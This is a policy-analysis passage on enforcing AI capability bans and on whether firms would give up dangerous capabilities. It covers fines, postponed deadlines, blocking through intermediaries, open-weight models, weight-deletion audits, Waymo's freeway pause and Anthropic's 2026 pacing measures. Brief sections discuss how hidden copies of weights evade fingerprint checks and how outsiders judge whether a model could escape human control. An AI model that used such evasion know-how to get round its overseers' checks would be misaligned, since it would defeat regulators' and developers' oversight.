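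## What makes a deadline enforceable

An inspector who suspects that a New York employer has skipped its bias audit at least knows whom to ask. A regulator looking for the owner of a nudification website may not. Identifying the provider is one of five conditions that seem to decide whether a deadline works:

1. The regulator can identify the provider, meaning the firm or person who offers the capability.
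2. The regulator can observe the capability well enough to tell whether it is still there.
3. The provider can switch it off for everyone the rule covers.
4. A penalty can reach the provider and costs enough to matter.
5. The provider believes that the date will hold.

Several entries in this table are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence might change a few of them.

| Case | Identify? | Observe? | Switch off? | Penalty? | Date believed? | Result |
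|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy apps in Illinois | Yes | Yes, though firms dispute what counts as therapy | Yes | Weak: $10,000 per violation | Yes | Ash left, Earkick changed its wording |
| Companions in China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three firms removed them for everyone |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not by nationality | Yes, including criminal penalties | Yes | Off within hours |
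| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Blocked, then changed |
| Meta's AI training in Brazil | Yes | Hardly, since training happens inside the firm | Yes | Weak: a tiny daily fine | Yes | Meta removed more than the order covered |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but it denied that the law applied | App gone, website open |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Downloads stopped, service changed |
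| Siri AI in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the Commission refused an exemption | Withheld from iPhones |
| Character.AI and minors | Yes | Partly | Only as well as it can tell ages | Yes, mainly through lawsuits | It set its own date | Chat ended for users it identified as minors |
| Nudification sites in the EU | Often not | Yes | Yes | Often not | Unknown | Nine of ten online on the first day |
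| Nudification services in Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Left the country |
| Image tools on Hugging Face | The host, yes; uploaders, less so | Yes | Hosted tools only | The host, yes; uploaders, unclear | Tested before the ban | Most of those tested undressed people |
| Emotion recognition at work in the EU | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if anyone finds out | Yes | Unknown |

All five conditions held for the Chinese companies and Anthropic, and they withdrew their capabilities on time. DeepSeek's case in Italy differed mainly in the penalty. The Garante knew who ran the chatbot and could open the website to see that it still worked, but it had little power over a company with no office outside China.

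Meta and Character.AI complicate the pattern, because both withdrew a feature that no regulator had the power, or perhaps even the wish, to make them withdraw. The conditions describe when a government can compel a withdrawal, but firms also withdraw features for their own reasons.

The result for emotion recognition is unknown because so few outsiders can observe the software. EU law helps a little by allowing the authorities that enforce product rules to buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. An official could therefore pose as a call-centre manager and ask a supplier for a demonstration, but only if someone already suspected that supplier.

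### When breaking the rule pays

The usual way to think about penalties comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into how much the offender values it. With probability p the offender keeps the income minus the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, U drops out and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Such a firm keeps a prohibited feature if the expected earnings exceed the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

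The AI Act's top fine, for prohibited practices such as nudification, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the text of Article 99 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €100 billion earns €50 million a month from a banned feature. It faces a fine of up to €7 billion. If it sees a 10% chance of being fined the full amount, the expected fine is €700 million, which is more than the €600 million the feature earns in a year, so the firm switches the feature off.

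The decision is close, though. At the same 10% chance of a fine, the feature's earnings would cover the expected fine after 14 months. They would cover it within a year if the firm put the chance below about 8.6%. The firm also shouldn't assume it would be fined the maximum, because Article 99 requires authorities to consider factors such as intent, cooperation and the money the offender made. If the firm expects half the maximum, seven months of earnings would be enough at 10%.

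Most other breaches of the Act, including failures to mark AI output, also carry a lower maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same figures for developers of general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots. The lower maximum would cut the expected fine for the firm in the example to €300 million, or six months of earnings.

A hypothetical nudification site with a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €3 million a year could be fined at most 7% of its turnover, or €0.7 million, because Article 99(6) caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two maximums. With a 10% chance of the full fine, the expected fine is €70,000, about nine days' profit. Even if the full fine were certain, the site would keep €2.3 million of the year's profit.

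Without the lower cap, the site would face a fine of up to €35 million. A 10% chance of the maximum would make the expected fine €3.5 million, more than the site makes in a year. The lower cap presumably exists so that an honest mistake doesn't ruin a start-up, but it also applies to a small company that sells only the prohibited product. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that "small mid-cap" companies, which have outgrown the small and medium-sized category, pay the lower amount for marking failures but face the higher one under the nudification ban.

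### Orders to stop

An order to stop, if it works, ends the feature's earnings, whereas a fine only takes a share of them. If authorities get the small site closed or blocked after two months, it has made €500,000 instead of €3 million, however unlikely the fine was. For a business like this, how soon somebody cuts it off matters far more than anything in Article 99.

The big firm would probably obey an order. The 2026 amendments let one EU body, the European Commission's AI Office, charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores a decision. The office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside the largest online platforms. For a firm with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum charge is about €13.7 million a day, while the feature brings in roughly €1.6 million a day.

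The Office must reach a decision before it can impose these daily penalties. When a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected breach, it has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the feature in the example would earn €200 million in that time. It must then send the firm its preliminary findings before ruling, and give the firm a reasonable period to comply. A nudification site that runs on someone else's model normally falls outside the Office's remit, so the daily penalties don't apply to it.

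### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real firms don't know p, the probability of a fine. A firm can guess at it under a law that has been in use for decades, but on 2 December 2026 there was no enforcement record for a ban that took effect that day. The probability also depends on the firm's behavior. It falls if the firm hides the feature and rises if the firm announces that it intends to ignore the law, which may be why so few firms announce this.

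The simple version also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing €7 billion as no worse than a certain loss of €700 million, while the full formula allows for attitudes to risk. Becker showed that a larger punishment deters people who dislike risk more than an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction does, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. A listed company, which answers to shareholders, probably dislikes risk. The owner of a small site may be more willing to take risks, because a fine can't take more than the company has, and the owner can abandon it and register another. If so, spending money on finding such owners would achieve more than raising the statutory fine.

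Governments have a reason to raise maximum fines instead of improving detection, because detection costs money and a higher maximum fine costs nothing until someone has to impose it. Becker saw the same pattern in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where punishments were harsh and the chance of capture was low. He suggested that judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is severe. A regulator might be similarly reluctant to fine a large employer €7 billion.

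Firms also face pressures other than fines. Character.AI faced lawsuits from bereaved families, Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, and Apple has to deal with the same Commission again over its next product. Some managers obey the law whatever the penalty. Becker allowed for that with a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to commit an illegal act, but the firm in the example seeks only profit. The model is better at showing when a fine is plainly too small than at predicting what a particular company will do.

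### Deadlines that move

All of this assumes that the deadline does not change. In 2026 the EU changed one of its most important AI deadlines six days before it arrived.

The AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A firm that can't meet these duties has to stop selling the system. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation that also banned nudification tools, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

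A firm that had to be ready by 2 August had little certainty before the summer. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 29 June. By then a careful firm would have finished most of the preparations that a less careful firm had not started and, as it turned out, had not needed to start.

The new dates may also exempt some systems permanently. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The European Union explains in the preamble that if one unit is sold before the date, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. The postponement therefore gave firms another 16 months to launch hiring software that may never have to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities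 must still comply by August 2030. The exemption also doesn't cover prohibited practices, so a nudification site isn't exempt even if it launched before the date.

Colorado went further and rewrote the duties. Its 2024 law on AI in important decisions about jobs, housing and health care was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a 2025 special session, lawmakers failed to agree on amendments and instead moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Governor Jared Polis had worried about the law's cost to businesses and local government.

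The June date didn't hold either. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the legislature repealed the provisions and re-enacted them "with new requirements" (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026) and a start date of 1 January 2027.

The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed: the duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Companies must still tell people when an automated system has been used in a decision about them, let them correct wrong information and, in some cases, offer a human review. Zweifel-Keegan noted in November, in *A view from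 DC* (2026), that the original law never took effect. A company that started its impact assessments in 2024 was therefore preparing for a duty that was repealed before it applied.

The lobbying continued in October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for at least twelve more months after it publishes the final rules. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. In the Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that such a statement doesn't bind anyone later and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the public too, because people can't tell from the statement which violations the state will overlook.

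### Why expected delay rewards waiting

Suppose preparing for a new duty costs a firm €10 million. If the firm waits and the deadline holds, the rush and a few weeks off the market cost it €30 million. If it waits and the legislature drops the duty, it pays nothing. On average, waiting costs less than preparing if the chance that the deadline holds is below one in three. After Colorado changed its deadline twice, a manager could reasonably have thought the chance was that low.

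A firm gains much less by waiting if the deadline is only postponed, because it still has to spend the €10 million later. It saves far more if lawmakers also weaken the duty, as Colorado did, or if products launched in the meantime escape it, as they can in the EU. Waiting can also help cause a postponement. If most firms are unprepared a month before the date, lawmakers must either postpone again or let the law take effect while much of the market is breaking it. Firms that prepared on time will have paid for work their competitors skipped.

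Bans on features of hosted products are less exposed to this problem. Anthropic switched off two models in an evening, so a firm can wait until the last day to see whether the deadline has been postponed and still comply. Firms have the most reason to gamble on a delay when compliance takes months of work, such as preparing documentation or building a new age check.

The EU argues that it had no sensible alternative. According to the preamble, neither the technical standards for high-risk systems nor the national authorities were ready. A firm that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law. Without one, each company would have had to guess what testing would be adequate, pay for it, and perhaps pay again when the standard appeared. Keeping the deadline would have hurt the conscientious firms most and might have pushed useful products off the market.

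This is a good argument for the first postponement, but it would be much weaker for a second, because the EU now has until December 2027 to finish the standards and chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are finished. It also doesn't justify exempting systems launched during the delay from the duties afterwards. And lawmakers didn't have to postpone everything at once. Crenshaw, who wanted more time for business, suggested as a fallback that Colorado phase in the obligations, starting with those that have the highest impact.

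The EU's treatment of AI-generated content was closer to that. From 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December, but those launched after 2 August got no extra time, so providers gained nothing by rushing out a product in the autumn. Everyone knew when the extension would end, and it ended on time. The nudification ban also began on schedule. An EU date can hold, though neither of these had to hold for long.

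### Reaching a provider through other companies

When a regulator can't find or fine a provider, it can turn to the companies the provider depends on. A nudification site needs hosting, a way for users to find it and usually a way to take payment. These suppliers tend to have offices and lawyers the regulator can contact, and other business to protect.

Each intermediary can restrict access in a different way. An app store can stop new downloads and updates, but Italians who already had DeepSeek's app kept it and could also use the website. A hosting company can take a site down until the owner moves it to another host, perhaps in a country where regulators' requests go unanswered. Search engines can make the site harder to find. Internet providers can block its address, which stops people who don't know how to get round a block and slows down the rest.

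Payment firms are a special case because they cut a site's earnings (Y in Becker's formula) but leave its tool running. That should work well against a site that sells credits for pictures and poorly against one that earns its money from advertising or accepts cryptocurrency. Six of the ten sites that reporters tested on 2 December produced a nude picture for free, so a payment block wouldn't have stopped those pictures that day. It would remove the commercial reason for offering free samples, though, and the sites might eventually close.

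The Garante had no power to make internet providers block DeepSeek over a breach of privacy law. Authorities enforcing the AI Act have broader powers because they can use the EU's general rules on unsafe products. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, an authority can demand that a website or app take down the offending content or display a warning. If that fails, it can order internet companies to restrict access. This power applies to any "online interface", which the European Union (2024) defines as any software, including a website or an app, that a business uses to give people access to its products. A nudification site seems to fit this definition, and if its anonymous owner ignored every letter, the authority could more easily show that no other measure would work.

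Blocking also has drawbacks. An app store that fears a penalty may remove lawful apps along with illegal ones, and it would struggle to judge whether an app complies with a rule about conversations, such as the Illinois therapy ban. A reviewer can see whether an app advertises therapy, but would have to talk to the chatbot for some time to learn how it responds to a user in distress.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

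Most of these measures fail for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A regulator can still act against someone who runs the model as a public service, because the service needs a host and an address, but it can do very little about someone who runs the model at home. The EU's ban on using nudification tools doesn't cover that person, because it applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still forbid the pictures, but the chance of anyone finding out is close to zero unless a victim complains.

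How much this matters depends on the size of the model. The largest open-weight language models need specialised servers that few people own, so most users reach them through a hosting company, which a regulator can order to stop offering them. Image models can be small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, so their users may not need a hosting company.

A deadline for a dangerous open-weight model works only if it falls before release. The nudification ban partly accounts for this by requiring safeguards at release and only reasonable corrections afterwards. It could hardly require more after release, because a developer can publish a safer version but users don't have to install it.

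### Disabling a model and deleting it

Even with a hosted model, withdrawal usually leaves the weights intact. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, customers could no longer use it, but Anthropic kept the weights and so could restore the model as soon as the government lifted the order. A company that deleted the weights and later wanted the model back would have to pay to train it again, and could do so only if it still had the data.

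In its 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to delete children's data and the algorithms built from it. A fine alone would have let the company keep what it had learned from data it should not have had. Deleting the algorithms removes that advantage, so companies have less to gain from breaking the rule.

The same deletion order would make less sense for a model that is dangerous only without its safeguards. The firm may be able to repair the safeguards, as Anthropic did with its new classifier, and deleting the model would also destroy its useful abilities. But if a government fears that thieves will steal the weights or that the developer's staff will misuse them, disabling public access does not help, and deletion may be the only complete remedy.

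A regulator can check most of a disabling order from outside. It can open ordinary accounts and send requests to the model from different places, at times the company doesn't expect. It also has to test the cloud services and business products that sell the same model, since one of these could still offer it after the company's own app has stopped. Outside tests can't show whether employees still use the model internally, so the regulator also needs server logs and people willing to talk. The AI Office can demand access to systems, inspect premises and question staff, which would let it get much of this evidence from the firms it supervises.

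Deletion is much harder to verify, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original. An inspector could start with an inventory of every place the weights have been, including backups, cloud partners and researchers' machines, and compare it with the storage and transfer logs. The inspector could also search the company's storage for files with the same digital fingerprint as the weights, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. But this search would find only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different fingerprint while leaving the model practically the same.

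The inspector would also have to look for models derived from the deleted one. A company may have trained a smaller model on the original's answers or adapted the original for a customer, and an order that names only the original would not cover these. Investigators can compare a suspect model's behavior with records of the deleted one, so an authority should copy the evidence it needs before the company erases anything. The AI Office can order firms to preserve data and documents for such purposes.

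After that, the regulator depends on people. It can require a senior manager to certify the deletion, with a personal penalty for lying, and it can protect employees who report a hidden copy. Neither measure proves that the model is gone, but both make it risky for a company to use a hidden copy openly, because a former engineer can recognise the model in a product on sale.

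## Whether firms would give up a capability when safety requires it

Inspectors, logs and signed certificates are meant to check on firms that would rather keep their models, and a firm that wanted to give up a dangerous capability would need much less monitoring. Most withdrawals so far happened under a law, an order or a lawsuit, so it is hard to tell how many firms would want to give one up.

A firm is able to withdraw a capability if it can technically switch it off. It is obedient if it does so when a government orders it to, and willing if it would do so when it could lawfully refuse, because it judges the capability too dangerous. Anthropic showed it was able and obedient when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, but it had just declined officials' request to switch it off.

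### The argument from past withdrawals

An optimist could argue like this:

1. AI firms have withdrawn capabilities at short notice.
2. The withdrawals that safety would require are similar to those.
3. So firms would make them.

Alibaba gave Qwen's users six days' notice before withdrawing a capability, and Anthropic withdrew one less than five hours after the letter arrived. These cases show that firms can quickly withdraw capabilities from hosted models, but the claim that they would do the same when safety requires it is less well supported.

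Firms mostly gave up capabilities that were marginal or easy to replace. The Chinese companies' assistants did not depend on their companion features, and Fable 5's customers could switch to an older model. The next dangerous capability might be the one that most customers pay for.

Compulsion accounts for many of the cases, which therefore reveal little about what the firms would have done otherwise.

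Many firms also got the capability back quickly. ChatGPT returned to Italy after four weeks, and Fable 5 returned in less than three. Managers who expect a short interruption only have to accept a few weeks of lost sales, which is much easier than giving up a product until researchers solve a problem that may take years.

The public record is also skewed, because firms don't announce that they noticed a danger and carried on, and they usually don't announce that they dropped a dangerous feature before launch. So the known cases can't show what proportion of firms would withdraw a capability.

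A firm that has withdrawn a capability once has working switches and staff who know how to do it, so the next withdrawal is easier. Governments learn too, as US officials did from the Fable 5 order. These are decent reasons for optimism, but most of this makes firms better at obeying orders and gives no one a reason to withdraw a capability voluntarily, even though doing so would be easier.

A stronger reply is that some firms withdrew more than they were ordered to. Often this was the easiest way to comply, as when Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality. For Meta in Brazil, it may have been a bargaining move. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, is a more interesting case because the danger was physical and the company stopped a service where nobody had told it to.

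### Waymo's freeway pause

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

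On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV's spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

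Waymo stopped selling driverless freeway rides that same day in all five metropolitan areas that had them, out of the 15 where it runs driverless cars. These included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The cars stayed on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

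The loss from giving up freeway rides is hard to estimate without knowing how many rides used a freeway. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, the most in any month so far. Some of those trips, such as those to a distant airport, would be impractical on city streets. Waymo had also paused freeway rides earlier in the year, and September's record followed a slow summer. The pause may have reduced ridership, but a slow summer can have many causes.

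The nationwide pause is real but limited evidence that Waymo was willing to give up a capability for safety. Waymo's cars were also driving in Phoenix, and it could hardly argue that the hazard existed only in California. If a car had hit a road worker in Arizona a week after California's finding, Waymo would have faced a serious lawsuit and a much harder negotiation with the DMV. Waymo also kept the freeway service running for several days after the two incidents and stopped only when the regulator acted.

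The earlier pause shows that Waymo was willing to stop, but it also raises a doubt about how firms decide that a danger has passed. After similar incidents in May, Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It began restoring the rides in late July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. According to the DMV, the cars then kept entering construction zones despite the corrections, so Waymo had restarted the rides before the problem was solved.

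California's DMV will now decide when the cars return, once Waymo has demonstrated a working fix, but in the other states Waymo can end the pause itself. If it waits there until the DMV is satisfied, that will be stronger evidence that it is willing to give up a capability for safety than its original decision to pause.

Waymo could also argue that taking its cars off freeways makes people less safe. It says its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Passengers who can't take a Waymo may drive themselves. But the 82% figure is an average that doesn't isolate construction zones, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software changes too often to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

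### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic gave something up without being ordered to. Amodei announced the company's measures on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some news reports described the measures as a single pause, but they affect different things.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident prompted the decision.

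Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This delayed some launches, according to Amodei's account in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

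The release pause withheld a launch, and the pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, so neither is a withdrawal. Anthropic's existing models stayed available, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so no customer lost anything.

The measures had downsides for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The release pause probably hurts more in the short run, because it holds back new products while competitors can sell theirs. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

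Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, the company had been listed only since 19 November, after a record $81 billion share offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and there were rumours that weekend that it had found new ways to break encryption. One morning's trading is therefore weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, but it suggests that shareholders won't always punish a short one.

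Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before. Amodei believes that visibly responsible behaviour attracts staff and pushes competitors to copy it. If he is right, the benefits of such caution offset some of what a firm gives up, and the firm might abandon it if those benefits ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

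A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay might not disrupt Anthropic's plans. The company could have just finished pretraining one set of models and have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. Outside evaluators may be a better check. Anthropic has given some of them, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access", which might let them find out whether a planned training run was really postponed.

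### How much time the measures buy

The day after Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published estimates of how the measures would affect the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later.

A six-week delay can shrink to three days because the estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one training run and continues the rest of its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models, so the run that starts in January should benefit from what they learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

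The group's estimates for other measures are much larger:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait of 14 days before research use, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
| Wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
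| Cap of 15% on the share of computing that goes to making AI more capable | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

Larsen and Dean (2026) give the last figure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They call it a rough estimate and assume the cap would start in January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates depend on the group's model, so the second is more a check on the arithmetic than independent support.

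The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it is unlikely to be satisfied with a six-week delay. Its reasoning about the pretraining delay is still sensible, because a firm that stops one activity and continues the others slows down less than its announcement suggests.

The estimate covers only how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei said his aim was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on those could be worthwhile even if the next model is just as capable, though nobody has measured the benefit.

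### When users demand a capability back

Customers can also pressure a firm into reversing a withdrawal. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to let paying subscribers use it again.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for reasons other than safety, so it could restore the model without admitting that it was taking a risk. A firm that had just called a model unsafe would find it more awkward to bring the model back. But the protest over GPT-4o came from people who liked the chatbot's personality. A firm that withdrew a tool hospitals or banks relied on would face stronger pressure, because those customers would have contracts and lawyers.

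Users of Doubao and Qwen also protested, but ByteDance and Alibaba still closed their companion features. One difference is that the Chinese companies were acting under a new regulation. An order can keep customer protests from reversing a withdrawal, because the firm has no power to restore the feature.

### What the laboratories have promised in writing

In June 2026 Anthropic refused to take down a model over a danger it considered minor. In November it held back models based on its own assessment. Both decisions are consistent with a company that is willing to be careful but wants to judge the risks itself.

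*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that every company safety policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. A threshold might be the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or to automate AI research. The company tests its models for these abilities. As a model approaches a threshold, the company has to guard the model's weights more closely and add safeguards before release.

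At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The policies of three leading laboratories differ in how firmly they promise to stop development or deployment. Companies revise these policies often, so any comparison depends on the date of each version.

| Policy | What should hold a model back | Who decides | What could loosen the promise |
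|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards stops a release; "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too | The company's leadership, with an internal advisory group; the board can reverse the decision | A competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model at a "critical capability level" needs an approved safety case before general release | Internal company bodies | Other companies do not adopt similar protections |
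| Anthropic, February 2026 | A significant risk of catastrophe, if Anthropic also leads the race | The company's leadership | A competitor is level or ahead |

Several of these terms were new. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in its April 2025 revision, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic made the largest change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what other companies did. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

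All three policies allow the firm to continue if a competitor does. This is defensible, because a careful firm that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But firms in this industry normally have a competitor that won't stop, so the exception could easily apply so often that the promise has little effect.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes it somewhat harder for a firm to quietly break the promises in its framework, but each firm still writes its own framework and can change it.

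Letting outsiders decide might help, though Westover (2026) doubts it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under the scheme he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it can't. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument of that kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would then have to make contested judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and firms might get official approval for models that are still dangerous.

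Amodei's essay makes an even broader promise. He calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gives no test for this in that passage, and the people who would have to change their minds have the most to lose by doing so. But Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November, nine months after it had stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors did. A firm's written policy is a poor guide to what it will do, because it may do either less or more than it promised.

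### A capability worth a third of revenue

A hypothetical company has $60 billion in annual sales. Its model has become so good at finding flaws in software that criminals could use it to shut down hospitals. Customers who use the same skill to protect their systems bring in a third of the company's revenue. The skill is part of the model's general ability to program, so the company can't remove it without making the model worse at everything else its customers want. A competitor sells an equally dangerous model and intends to keep selling it.

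The security customers alone are worth about $385 million a week. But since the company can't isolate the skill, it would have to withdraw the whole model or fall back on a weaker one, which would also put some of the other $40 billion at risk. Many of the criminals would switch to the competitor. If nine in ten did, the company would give up billions of dollars and stop only a tenth of them.

So even managers who cared only about safety might keep selling. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. Suppose a firm believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if the firm develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. If the firm stops, the competitor takes over and the chance falls to 60%.

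That leaves out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to stop. Suppose that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, a figure invented here for illustration. If q is the probability that the firm's example brings about a general halt, stopping is better when

95q + 60(1 − q) > 80

which means that q has to be above about 57%. Few managers would be that confident in the force of their example. The trouble is that every firm can reason in the same way about its competitors. The 80% and the 60% are also the firm's own opinion of itself and of people it is trying to beat.

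Yara AI closed its mental health chatbot over safety concerns while other chatbots stayed available. This is the past case most similar in structure, but Yara had much less to lose than a company with $60 billion in annual sales.

Fable 5 also matches the imagined case in that its skill at hacking was hard to separate from its skill at programming. Anthropic responded with a filter, and a firm in the imagined case would probably try one first too.

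Revenue may have influenced ByteDance's decision to keep companions in Maoxiang, where they were the product, since the company withdrew them where they earned little. Character.AI gave up more of its main product, but only for minors and under pressure from lawsuits.

Anthropic's release pause is the best evidence on how competition affects a firm's willingness to give up a capability, because the company held back new models while its rivals could release their own. It will become a much better test if the pause lasts into 2027 and customers start to leave. Waymo's freeway pause is a weaker comparison because the company could suspend freeway driving and keep most of its business.

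Apple's delay of Siri AI, OpenAI's block in Italy and Meta's in Brazil provide little evidence of whether firms would give up a capability when safety requires it, because those disputes were about competition and personal data.

Going by this record, the imagined company would probably add filters, delay its next model and ask the government to restrain all AI firms at once. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has already proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to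 pace the US frontier*, 2026).

If the order also bound the competitor, the company would still lose the $20 billion, but its other customers would have less reason to leave, and the criminals could no longer just switch to the competitor. Managers who would never have withdrawn the model alone might then accept the order with little resistance.
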